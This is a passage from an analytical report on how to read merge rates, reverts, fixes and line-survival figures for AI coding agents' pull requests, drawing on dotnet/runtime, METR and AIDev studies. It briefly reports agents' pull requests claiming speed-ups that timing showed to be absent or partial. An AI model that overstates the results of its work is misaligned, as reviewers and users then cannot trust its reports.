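Of the 535 merged agent pull requests, 280 (52%) contain at least one commit that a person pushed directly. By comparison, 10.3% of merged human pull requests contain commits from someone other than the author. Toub does not report how large the added commits were, so the 52% could include anything from a corrected word to a rewritten function. People wrote 838 of the 2,170 commits that followed the first human comment on each merged agent pull request, and the agent wrote the rest. About 30% of these pull requests merged with no commits after that comment.

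Agent pull requests with human commits had a merge rate of 86.2%, and those without had 55.1%. Engineers choose which pull requests to work on, and few will repair one they expect to reject, so the 31-point gap can't be read as the effect of their help.

Suppose that help makes no difference at all. Out of 100 pull requests, 68 are going to merge and 32 are not, whatever anyone does. Engineers tidy up 36 of the 68 and, before giving up, 6 of the 32. The two rates are then

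$$\frac{36}{36+6} \approx 86\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{32}{32+26} \approx 55\%$$

which are the rates in the record. Help surely did rescue some pull requests in reality, but these figures can't show how many. The group without human commits also probably includes nearly all of those in which the agent changed nothing, and many of the drafts that expired. If all 112 expired drafts belong there, removing them takes its rate from 55.1% to 72.6%.

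The same choice also makes it hard to tell how the agent does alone. The 55.1% is not its merge rate without help, because that group excludes the pull requests that engineers improved, some of which would have merged unchanged.

### Comments and reverts

Merged pull requests from the agent drew a median of 10 comments, versus 7 for merged human ones. About a quarter of the agent's merged pull requests had more than 20 comments, compared with 15.5% of the human ones. Microsoft (2025) had told readers of its .NET blog to expect more rounds of feedback on Copilot's pull requests. Part of the difference may come from how comments were counted, since the totals include bot messages and the agent's own replies.

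Toub also had Opus 4.6 sort the human comments on merged pull requests. It labelled 45% as specific suggestions about the code and only 1.8% as questions about the whole approach. Toub infers that the agent generally understood what was wanted. However, a pull request with a hopeless approach would normally have been closed without being merged, so the sample leaves most of them out. He acknowledges some of this bias.

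Maintainers later reverted 3 of the 535 merged agent pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of the other 4,251 (0.8%). Toub rightly calls the difference statistically meaningless. Three cases in 535 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 1.6%, so the agent's changes could be several times less likely than the others to need reverting, or twice as likely. Faults had also had little time to appear. Use of the agent grew so quickly that 59% of its pull requests dated from 2026 and were at most twelve weeks old when Toub counted. He also searched only for pull requests with "revert" in the title, which leaves out every fault that someone repaired with an ordinary fix. The figures do rule out a revert rate as high as one in ten.

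### Nine pull requests from a phone

On 6 January 2026, Toub flew across the United States to Redmond. He couldn't charge his laptop, so while watching a film he went through the project's open issues on his phone and assigned some to the agent. By the time he landed, he had opened nine pull requests. Seven were merged, including a fix for a number overflow, a faster way to list the files in a directory, and a cleanup that touched 112 files.

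During the cleanup, the agent searched only part of the repository for the obsolete lines until Toub told it to search the rest. Of the two pull requests closed without merging, one was an experiment with a new data structure, and the agent's description advised against merging it. The other led Toub and the reviewers to decide that the change was wrong and that the issue behind it should also be closed.

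His account is partly self-critical. A careful review of changes like these takes 30 to 60 minutes each, so in one flight he had created between five and nine hours of work for other people. A week later, three of the nine were still open, although he had been reminding the reviewers. The project's speed was now limited by how fast people could read code rather than how fast they could write it. A later section discusses this problem in projects that never asked for the code.

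Told alone, the flight would make an impressive demonstration, and unlike most it includes the failures. Nine attempts still say little about the rate of success. If the agent's true merge rate were only 40%, the chance that seven or more of nine would merge is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{9-k}\approx 2.5\%$$

and if the true rate were 97%, seven or fewer would merge in about 3% of such batches. With the usual 95% standard, then, the flight is compatible with any rate from roughly 40% to 97%. Even that range assumes nine independent draws, when in fact one expert picked all nine tasks in one sitting. The full record puts the rate for January at 71.2%, so the flight was an ordinary day for the agent. Nobody could have known that from the flight.

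An expert's skill at choosing suitable tasks may matter less than the story suggests, at least within the team. Seventy engineers used the agent, and the ten who used it most had a combined merge rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.1% for the other sixty. However, all of them had maintainer rights, so they knew the code well enough to describe a problem and judge the answer.

### Six other repositories

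The margin of error for the whole record is only about 3 points either way, but it applies to just one repository. Toub therefore adds figures for six other Microsoft-maintained repositories over the same ten months.

| Repository | Contents | Lines (millions) | Agent pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| microsoft/aspire | Tools for cloud applications | 2.3 | 1,130 | 64.8% |
| dotnet/runtime | Core of .NET | 14.2 | 878 | 67.9% |
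| dotnet/efcore | Database access | 1.8 | 129 | 69.2% |
| dotnet/aspnetcore | Web framework | 2.7 | 254 | 71.2% |
| dotnet/roslyn | C# and Visual Basic compilers | 9.5 | 263 | 74.7% |
| modelcontextprotocol/csharp-sdk | Library that connects AI models to tools | 0.1 | 182 | 77.3% |
| dotnet/extensions | Mainly libraries for using AI | 0.5 | 127 | 79.7% |

He attributes the csharp-sdk library's good result to its youth. It began in 2025, has no old conventions to follow, and mostly implements a written specification, which removes a lot of ambiguity. Its pull requests merged in a median of 17 hours, against 50 for dotnet/runtime, and fewer of them needed commits from people. The two smallest repositories do have the two highest rates. Age explains less than he suggests, because Aspire started only in 2023 and ranks last, while the roslyn compilers have decades of history and rank third.

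How a team uses the agent may matter as much as the code. The agent opened 32% of all pull requests in Aspire, compared with 14% in dotnet/runtime, and a team that tries it on nearly everything will reject a larger share of its pull requests. Aspire's maintainers may also reject more pull requests from everybody, but Toub gives no human merge rates for the six projects. He chose the six for their contrasts, not at random, from about sixty .NET repositories that had used the agent. The agent's merge rates vary by 15 percentage points among these projects, which share an employer and some of their engineers.

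The low rate has not hurt Aspire's standing inside Microsoft. In Boldstart's *How Microsoft tests its own developer tools*, a Microsoft speaker presents the Aspire team as an example for others to copy. TechSpot reports that David Fowler, who leads work on Aspire, has since said "Typing code is absolutely over". Both statements are consistent with the figures, because the agent had 717 pull requests merged in Aspire, more than in any of the other six, and a team can stop typing code while still rejecting a third of what an agent writes.

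### An insider's count of public data

Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, so Toub was assessing his own employer's product. He has since worked on the product itself, using Copilot to port the software that runs its agents to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes that port, which came to 800,000 lines. The agent's two heaviest users in dotnet/runtime, Toub and his colleague jkotas, were also the main judges of its work. They started about 28% of the agent pull requests and wrote 36% of the human comments on them.

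His stake in the result shows more in his interpretation than in his counts. The adjustments he proposes to the 67.9% rate all raise it, and he leaves out the cost of the agent's computing time and the extra test runs, though he says so. But he reports the unadjusted rate first, and he includes the bad month, the pull requests that strangers had laughed at and the 20-commit attempt that failed. More importantly, all 878 pull requests are public, so anyone can recount them, read the closed ones and disagree with a label. The reasons for closing are weaker evidence, since a model assigned them and another reader might sort them differently.

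As of mid-September 2026, Toub's list of posts on Microsoft's developer blog showed no second count. When he counted, the agent worked only on Linux in dotnet/runtime and could not test code written for Windows. GitHub had improved this the month before, but the team had not yet been able to use the improvement. The agent's share of merged pull requests has grown since then. In a talk at the end of May, *個人的な目線でのdotnet/runtimeの動向* ("Trends in dotnet/runtime from a personal viewpoint"), prozolic (2026), an outside contributor to the project, counted 2,945 pull requests merged since January, about 21% of them by Copilot, compared with 11% in Toub's ten months. That makes roughly 620 merged agent pull requests in under five months, more than in Toub's whole record, but prozolic did not count those closed without merging, so there is no newer merge rate to compare with 67.9%.

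dotnet/runtime has about 28% fewer active maintainers to review pull requests than at its peak in 2023, according to *Repo Health Metrics* (2026), a set of charts last updated in June.

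## What does it mean that a pull request was merged?

A merge means that one person with the right to accept a change chose to accept it at the time. That choice depends on the quality of the code, but also on how much the maintainer trusts whoever sent it, whether a release is approaching, how strict the project usually is, and how easily someone could fix a fault later. Georgi Gerganov, for example, approved the llama.cpp change without running any tests himself. The merge rates for Devin and for dotnet/runtime nevertheless count every merge as a success and every closed pull request as a failure.

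### What maintainers go by

Claims about speed are a good test of how much a merge proves, because anyone can rebuild the program and time it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make a program faster. In one of them, Codex changed wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, so that zooming would reuse stored frequency data instead of recalculating them. The project's owner merged the 19-line change four minutes after opening it, with no review or comment. The new code checks whether the stored data belong to the current sound but never records which sound they came from, so the program still recalculates the frequencies every time it draws decoded audio.

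The researchers rebuilt and timed 30 merged changes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three made the program faster but by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover. The researchers picked changes that were practical to rebuild and included test changes, so the proportions may not hold for merged pull requests in general.

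The agent's history in a repository predicted acceptance better than almost anything about the change itself. Maintainers merged just over 30% of changes from agents with the least history in the repository and 70% from those with the most. They merged only 3 of the 48 changes from accounts for which GitHub recorded no earlier connection to the project. Changes with tests were merged no more often than those without. The only consistent difference in the code was that merged changes deleted more. Deletions made up 26% of the lines they touched, compared with 15% for rejected changes.

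This looks like trust, but a repository's history with an agent can also reflect the quality of the agent's changes. Maintainers who set the agent up well, as dotnet/runtime's eventually did, will get better changes from it and keep merging them.

In a broader study, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, trained simple models to predict merges from what is visible when a pull request opens, such as the length of the description, the number of lines changed and the repository's popularity. None of the models analysed what the code did, yet the best ones reached an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines the share of predicted merges that really happened with the share of real merges that the model caught. The score is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "merged" gives

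$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

where $p$ is the merge rate, or 0.86 if maintainers merge 75%. The same repositories could also appear in both the training and the test data, so a model could recognise a project by its popularity figures and learn how often it says yes. Even so, a decision that software can predict this well without reading the code is a weak measure of the code.

### Good code in closed pull requests

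Maintainers often close a pull request without judging its code. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons behind 92 rejected pull requests made with Claude Code. Nobody had given a reason for 59 of them (64.1%). Of the 32 with a clear reason, 11 were rejected in favor of another solution, five existed only to trigger the project's automatic checks, three were too large to review and three had become obsolete. Only four were rejected for technical faults, such as poor design or a broken user interface.

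Agents also close their own pull requests. Devin closed 37 of its 101 rejected performance pull requests itself after a week without activity, and no person had commented on 26 of those. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of the rejections they studied.

Code that was rejected without explanation may still have been bad. The same researchers timed 23 rejected changes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement. The improvement was real in six, partly real in four, and absent in the other 13. Six of those 13 made the program slower, one of them by a factor of 80 on a small database query. Maintainers had asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejections, so they may have been right to reject many of these changes without knowing it.

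Other studies differ on how often faulty code causes rejection. Research that Farrag reviews attributes most rejections to reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. Another study in the same review found that functional failures dominate, but it looked at rejected pull requests with review comments. A reviewer who comments has probably found something wrong, so that sample will contain more faulty code than rejections in general.

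### Asking maintainers to decide again

In March 2026, the evaluation group METR published an experiment that removes many of these influences. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, with automated tests that check whether a solution works. METR wanted to know whether maintainers would accept the solutions that pass these tests.

Four maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 issues. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, and 265 of these had passed the tests. The other 31 appear to be failed changes that METR included as a check. The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects, and either accepted each change or asked for more work. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus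 if other reviewers rated their reviews highly.

METR asked maintainers to review a mix of AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that some of the changes came from people, but not which ones. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

This shows that a second maintainer's answer can easily differ from the first one's, even about code that a project has already accepted. It does not mean that a third of the original merges were mistakes. Standards may have risen since, the reviewer was often not the person who had merged the change, and a maintainer who wanted a small correction had to count it as a request for changes. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, and they disagreed with the original decisions mostly over the last details.

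METR used the 68% to adjust the results for the models. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

so the model does half as well as the human changes did under the same reviewers. This correction is sensible but rough. With only 47 human changes, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 53% to 81%, which would turn the 34% into anything from 64% to 42%. It also treats reviewers' errors as going only one way. Suppose the maintainers wrongly refuse 32% of acceptable changes, as the adjustment assumes, but also wrongly accept 10% of unacceptable ones. The share $q$ of changes that are really acceptable then satisfies

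$$0.68\,q + 0.10\,(1-q) = 0.34$$

which gives 41% instead of 50%.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

After the adjustment, the share of solutions that maintainers accepted was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, rather than 35 points below. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. Roughly half of the passing AI changes would therefore be unacceptable even after allowing for noise.

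The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a change: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the problem. They gave the last two even though the changes had passed the tests, so fussiness about style can't explain the whole gap. The results were also very similar when METR counted every change that was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

Working code can still be unacceptable. Lu and colleagues give an example from FrontierCode, the benchmark for which maintainers wrote the grading criteria. The model had to create one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning, but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new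 place. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the change.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed for pytest, so there is no way to tell whether the project has higher standards or METR happened to recruit a strict reviewer.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

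| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are uncertain because most tasks are similar in length, but the last two columns differ widely for every model after the first.

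METR stresses that the comparison with people is unequal. The human changes had been reviewed and revised before their projects merged them, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. In a real project, the agent or its user can usually correct the code after a reviewer requests changes. The maintainers also had no automatic checks to run, the issues were old, and some reviewers may have recognised the human changes. METR did help the models in some ways, by removing their leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

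### Were the models getting better?

METR estimates that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available when released. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate. METR calls the evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly weak.

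Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues from METR's data that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The blog post compares three descriptions of the acceptance rates by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the rest. A flat line had the lowest error, 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up followed by a plateau and 0.0129 for a steadily rising line.

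With five models, this is a very weak test. Each line is fitted to only four points, and a rising line requires estimating two numbers from them, while a flat line requires one. The flat line can therefore easily score better even if the true rate is rising. Acceptance rates also don't capture some kinds of progress. METR found that Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected changes now passed the tests and were refused only for code quality. That is an improvement, since style is much easier to fix than code that doesn't work.

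In a LessWrong discussion of *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one reader objected that METR had mixed the companies' strongest models with cheaper ones, which makes any trend harder to see. The sample also ends with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it misses the jump in quality that many users noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Another reader thought "mergeable" was too vague to measure, because large projects would reject most of the AI-written code that this reader merges automatically in a one-person project.

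METR doesn't appear to have repeated the experiment with newer models, and doing so on the same tasks would now be difficult. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark because models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also warned that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked 27 issues and found only one where they would have accepted such a change, so the assumption probably had little effect on the result.

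FrontierCode is the closest thing to a newer measurement. Lu and colleagues cite METR's findings as a reason for building it. Tests and a language model grade each solution against the maintainers' criteria, without a maintainer reviewing it. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. In October, Cognition reported 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on the harder second version. This suggests that models have continued to improve at writing acceptable code. But the tasks changed between the two versions, and FrontierCode has no counterpart to METR's 68% because it doesn't grade human changes the same way.

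### Counting merges in bulk

METR studied a few hundred decisions closely, while other researchers count tens of thousands, mostly with AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests on GitHub. The first release had 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). A later release had 932,791, and the version Qi and colleagues used had 2.7 million.

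Most studies use only a small part of the dataset, from repositories with a minimum number of stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. A minimum of 100 stars reduces the dataset from 932,791 pull requests to 33,596, or 3.6%. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) attributes 21,799 of these to Codex, 4,970 to Copilot, 4,827 to Devin, 1,541 to Cursor and 459 to Claude Code. The dataset does not record whether an agent worked alone or under close direction.

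Watanabe and colleagues gathered their own sample before AIDev existed. They searched pull request descriptions for "Generated with Claude Code" between February and April 2025, in repositories with at least 10 stars. They matched each pull request they found with one that lacked the phrase, by the same developer in the same project. This comparison is better than most because it holds the developer's standing with the project constant.

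| | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 567 | 567 |
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged ones with no later commits | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Median lines added | 48 | 24 |
| Median length of description | 355 words | 56 words |

The difference in merge rate is statistically significant, but the difference in the share of merged pull requests that went in unchanged is not. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all submitted pull requests that were merged unchanged, which is 46% for Claude Code and 53% for humans. When developers revised Claude's code, they most often fixed bugs (47.7% of the revised pull requests), and Claude helped with the revision in 41.1% of cases.

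Two features of the sample probably raise both merge rates. The researchers dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests because they couldn't find enough human-written ones by the same developer, which would mainly remove newcomers to a project. A pull request also counts as "unchanged" if nobody revised it after it was opened, even if the developer had spent an afternoon correcting Claude's code beforehand.

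### When only bots review

Many projects now also use review bots, programs that comment on pull requests automatically. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compares agent pull requests in AIDev that had comments only from bots with those that had comments only from people. It excludes any that a reviewer had formally approved or sent back for changes, because bots alone never did either.

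| Who commented | Total | Merged | Closed | Still open | Merged, of all | Merged, of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots | 281 | 127 | 98 | 56 | 45.2% | 56.4% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 804 | 254 | 118 | 68.4% | 76.0% |

The published figures, 45% and 68%, count open pull requests as not merged. The other merge rates in this discussion exclude open pull requests, and excluding them here narrows the gap from 23 percentage points to 20.

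Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to noisy comments. They found that in 60.2% of the closed pull requests that only bots had reviewed, at most 30% of the comments raised anything important. But they didn't examine the comments on merged ones, which may have been just as noisy. A simpler explanation is that people comment on changes they care about. If nobody wants a change, it gets only automatic comments and stays open until someone closes it, however good the bot is. The figures don't show that adding a human reviewer would have led to more merges.

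### Why studies of the same data disagree

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that projects accepted 45% of Copilot's pull requests and 83% of Codex's. Pinna and colleagues, who also used AIDev, found that 68% of Copilot's were accepted. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 6,774 of the 11,048 closed pull requests from all the agents were merged, or 61%. Research cited in *VeeReview* (2026) found that 46% of agents' bug fixes were rejected.

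| Source | What it counted | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* | Codex | 83% |
| Qi and colleagues | Codex, performance changes | 73% |
| Pinna and colleagues | Copilot, with a comment or review from someone else | 68% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | All agents, at least 500 stars | 61% |
| Qi and colleagues | Copilot, performance changes | 50% |
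| *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* | Copilot | 45% |
| Qi and colleagues | Devin, performance changes | 30% |

The mix of agents in a sample can by itself greatly change the overall merge rate. With merge rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot, a sample with nine Codex pull requests for every Copilot one would have an overall rate of 79%, and the reverse mix would have a rate of 49%. Codex accounts for 65% of the 33,596 pull requests in popular repositories, so an overall figure for "AI agents" from that set mostly reflects Codex.

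Much of the difference in merge rates between agents comes from who does the merging. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code work under their user's own account, and Qi and colleagues found that the same person then merged 81%, 95% and 84% of the successful pull requests. Two-thirds of these self-merges took less than an hour, nearly always without a written comment. Copilot and Devin have bot accounts, so their pull requests are always merged from a different account. A high merge rate for Codex may therefore mainly show that developers submit agent code they have already decided to keep. Self-merging doesn't explain all of the difference, because Cursor's users also merge their own work and its merge rate was only 42%.

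Developers merging their own pull requests may also have raised the 83.8% merge rate that Watanabe and colleagues found. If developers in that sample merged their own Claude Code work as often as developers in Qi and colleagues' sample did, only about 76 of the 475 merges reflect an independent maintainer's judgement.

Requiring a comment from somebody else, as Pinna and colleagues did, removes these silent self-merges. But it also removes pull requests that everybody ignored, which can raise the merge rate. Pinna and colleagues kept 2,194 of AIDev's 4,970 Copilot pull requests. If the 45% merge rate applies to all 4,970, only about 27% of the ones they removed had been merged.

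Popular projects generally merge a smaller share of AI-written pull requests. Qi and colleagues found a merge rate of 64% in repositories with up to 347 stars and 44% in those with 2,577 or more. A study that only includes repositories with at least 500 stars will therefore tend to report a lower rate than one that starts at 10. The difference varies by agent. Copilot's rate was 61% in the less popular group and 42% in the more popular one, Codex's was nearly the same in both, and Devin's was higher in the more popular group, at 35% compared with 19%.

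Open pull requests can distort the merge rate whether researchers include them or not. Counting them as failures lowers the rate, because maintainers will still merge some of them. Leaving them out raises it if the data are recent, because maintainers merge faster than they reject. In Qi and colleagues' sample, the median merge took 1.2 hours and the median rejection took 24.3 hours. Suppose maintainers will eventually merge 57 of 100 new pull requests. If the timing matched that sample, they would have merged about 28 and closed about nine after one hour, for a merge rate of 75% among those decided. Researchers can avoid this by waiting a few weeks after the last pull request opens before counting.

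## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged?

A maintainer who merges a change can judge only what is visible at the time. Many faults appear later, when users do something the tests didn't cover or another developer tries to build on the code. Bun's team, for example, fixed 19 regressions in the eight weeks after the port passed its tests on every platform.

Researchers can't observe reliability directly, so they count events recorded in the repository. A revert is the clearest sign of a problem, but reverts are rare. Later fixes are more common, but it is hard to match a fix to the change that caused the fault. Later changes to the lines a pull request added are very common and easy to count, but most have nothing to do with faults.

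### Reverts and fixes

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests from the AIDev dataset for 90 days.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Human | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the rates for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. All six rates are probably too high. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and looked for later commits to that file whose messages suggested a revert. Some of those commits may have reversed somebody else's change to the file, which may be why the human rate is 11.5% when dotnet/runtime's was 0.8%. The human pull requests also come from 810 repositories in which all the agents together had only 9,750 pull requests. Kraishan followed 17,756 from Codex alone, so at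 least 45% of Codex's pull requests come from other projects, where reverts may be rarer for everyone.

The same study searched the added code for patterns that often accompany security faults, such as a password written into the program. Such patterns appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but longer changes have more room for these patterns, and its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people.

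Size has the opposite effect on Kraishan's measure of churn, the number of later commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines in the pull request. Claude Code looks best on this measure, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were almost ten times as long, so the number of later commits must have been roughly the same.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked whether each later fix repaired the earlier change. They first looked for pull requests that fixed something in one of the same files within 30 days, and found them for 22.9% of their full set of agent pull requests. They then used a language model, tested against human judgements, to check each pair, which lowered the share to 4.5%. Counting every fix to the same file would therefore have overstated the repair rate about fivefold.

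In the period with data on both agent and human pull requests, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones, or about one extra fix for every 75 merged. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The way AIDev was built could have produced this gap. The dataset aims to include every pull request by the five agents but only a sample of human ones, 6,618 from 818 repositories, or about eight per repository. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes in this dataset, so they would have missed many fixes made by people. Missing those fixes would lower the measured rate more for human code, because people made 89% of the fixes to it and only 27% of the fixes to agent code. If the sample held half of the human fixes, counting the rest would raise the rates to about 4.7%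 for agent code and 4.4% for human code. If it held a third, human code would have the higher rate.

### Measuring how long lines last

Most of the other studies follow individual lines until someone changes or deletes them. Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, and some have been followed for a year but others for only a few months. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients still alive at the end of a trial, accounts for both problems.

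Suppose a project merges ten lines at different times. One changes on day 10. By day 20 the study has ended for three others, which were merged last and are still unchanged. That leaves six lines, and two of them change on day 30. Calling 70% of the lines unchanged would be too generous, since nobody knows what happened to the three lines after day 20. Leaving those three out altogether would give 57%, which ignores the 20 days that they did survive. The Kaplan–Meier formula uses each line for as long as it was watched:

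$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of lines that change at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that were unchanged and still in the study just before then. In the example, the estimate is $\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{4}{6}=60\%$. Plotting the estimate day by day gives a survival curve, which starts at 100% and steps down at each change.

A hazard ratio compares how fast two groups change. Suppose 1 in 100 of the human lines that are still unchanged changes each week. A hazard ratio of 1.5 for agent code means that 1.5 in 100 of the unchanged agent lines change each week. After 26 weeks, 77% of the human lines and 68% of the agent lines would be unchanged. With a ratio of 1.11, 75% of the agent lines would be unchanged. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines change more slowly than human lines.

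### Sound or neglected

A line of code can stay unchanged because it is correct, or because nobody uses it, reads it or wants to risk changing it. The wavesurfer.js change that failed to save any work still leaves the display looking right, so its lines could remain for years and count as long-lived code.

Later changes to AI-written code are equally ambiguous evidence of its quality. In one project, a commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to pass an automatic style check, and 111 of the changes affected only names, values or layout. Developers also change good code to extend it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) therefore treats a change as neutral.

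How long code lasts also depends on the kind of file it is in. Lines in new files and test files tend to last longer, whoever wrote them, and some agents add more of these files than people do. Their code may therefore last longer more because of the task than because of the code's quality.

### Studies that disagree

In a study first published in January 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested the idea that agent code is disposable, meaning that projects merge it quickly and soon rewrite it. They compared agent and human lines in the same repositories and found a hazard ratio of 0.83 when every pull request counted equally, so agent code was changed later than human code. When every line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91, and the difference between agent and human code could have been due to chance.

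They use an imaginary repository to explain the difference between counting lines and counting pull requests. One human pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. Another 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the human-written lines but affects only 1% of the human pull requests. Both figures are correct, but the second shows what happens to a typical contribution.

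Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. They checked the lines in each pull request's first commit after three days, one week and three weeks, and found that lines written by humans lasted slightly longer than those written by any of the five agents in their study.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no clear difference in how quickly agent and human lines were changed (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45). By the end, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were unchanged, but the agent lines were younger on average and had had less time to change. The hazard ratio accounts for this difference in age.

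The reasons for changes did differ between agent and human code. Commits that corrected something changed agent-written lines at 1.49 times the rate for human-written lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. An automatic scanner also reported serious security weaknesses 1.51 times as often per line in agent code as in human code.

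Agent code did worse in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in that share. This fits the idea that review catches faults, but the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explain only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller also suggest that weak testing plays a part, but in their table the projects that changed more test files had higher ratios, a result that could be due to chance.

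### Eighty-eight ways to analyse the same code

In November 2026, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested how much such results depend on method in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They reanalysed the data from their January study in 88 ways. The data cover 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories. Each analysis compares human code with code from either Devin or four agents they call "human-supervised" (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). That label describes how people usually work with these products, not how each pull request was made.

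Some common methods of tracking changes to code are inaccurate. One follows a line by its number in the file, so adding a line above it can look like a change. When a researcher checked 300 lines by hand, only 36% of the changes this method reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows the line itself. Including generated files also inflated the share of lines attributed to humans that had changed, from 25% to 46.5%, mostly because one project kept rebuilding a single large file.

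Devin's result also depends on other choices, all of them defensible. Its hazard ratio is 0.90 if each line counts equally, 1.19 if each pull request does, and 1.56 if each block of neighbouring lines does. A single pull request to pdfme, a library for making PDF files, explains much of this difference. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's code in the study, and only 4.8% of those lines changed. Without it, the per-line ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42.

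How the researchers calculated the margin of error had the biggest effect. Like pull requests, lines from the same repository aren't independent, because a single commit can change thousands of them. For example, ten projects might have 1,000 agent lines each and ten others 1,000 human lines each, with every project having a 50% chance of reformatting all its code. If six of the agent projects and four of the human projects do so, 60% of agent lines and 40% of human lines will have changed. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time with ten projects on each side, but practically never with 10,000 independent lines on each side.

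The table shows the 22 analyses for each group that compare code across all repositories.

| Code | What the margin of error treats as independent | Changed later than human code | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Lines | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Devin | Pull requests | 0 | 13 | 9 |
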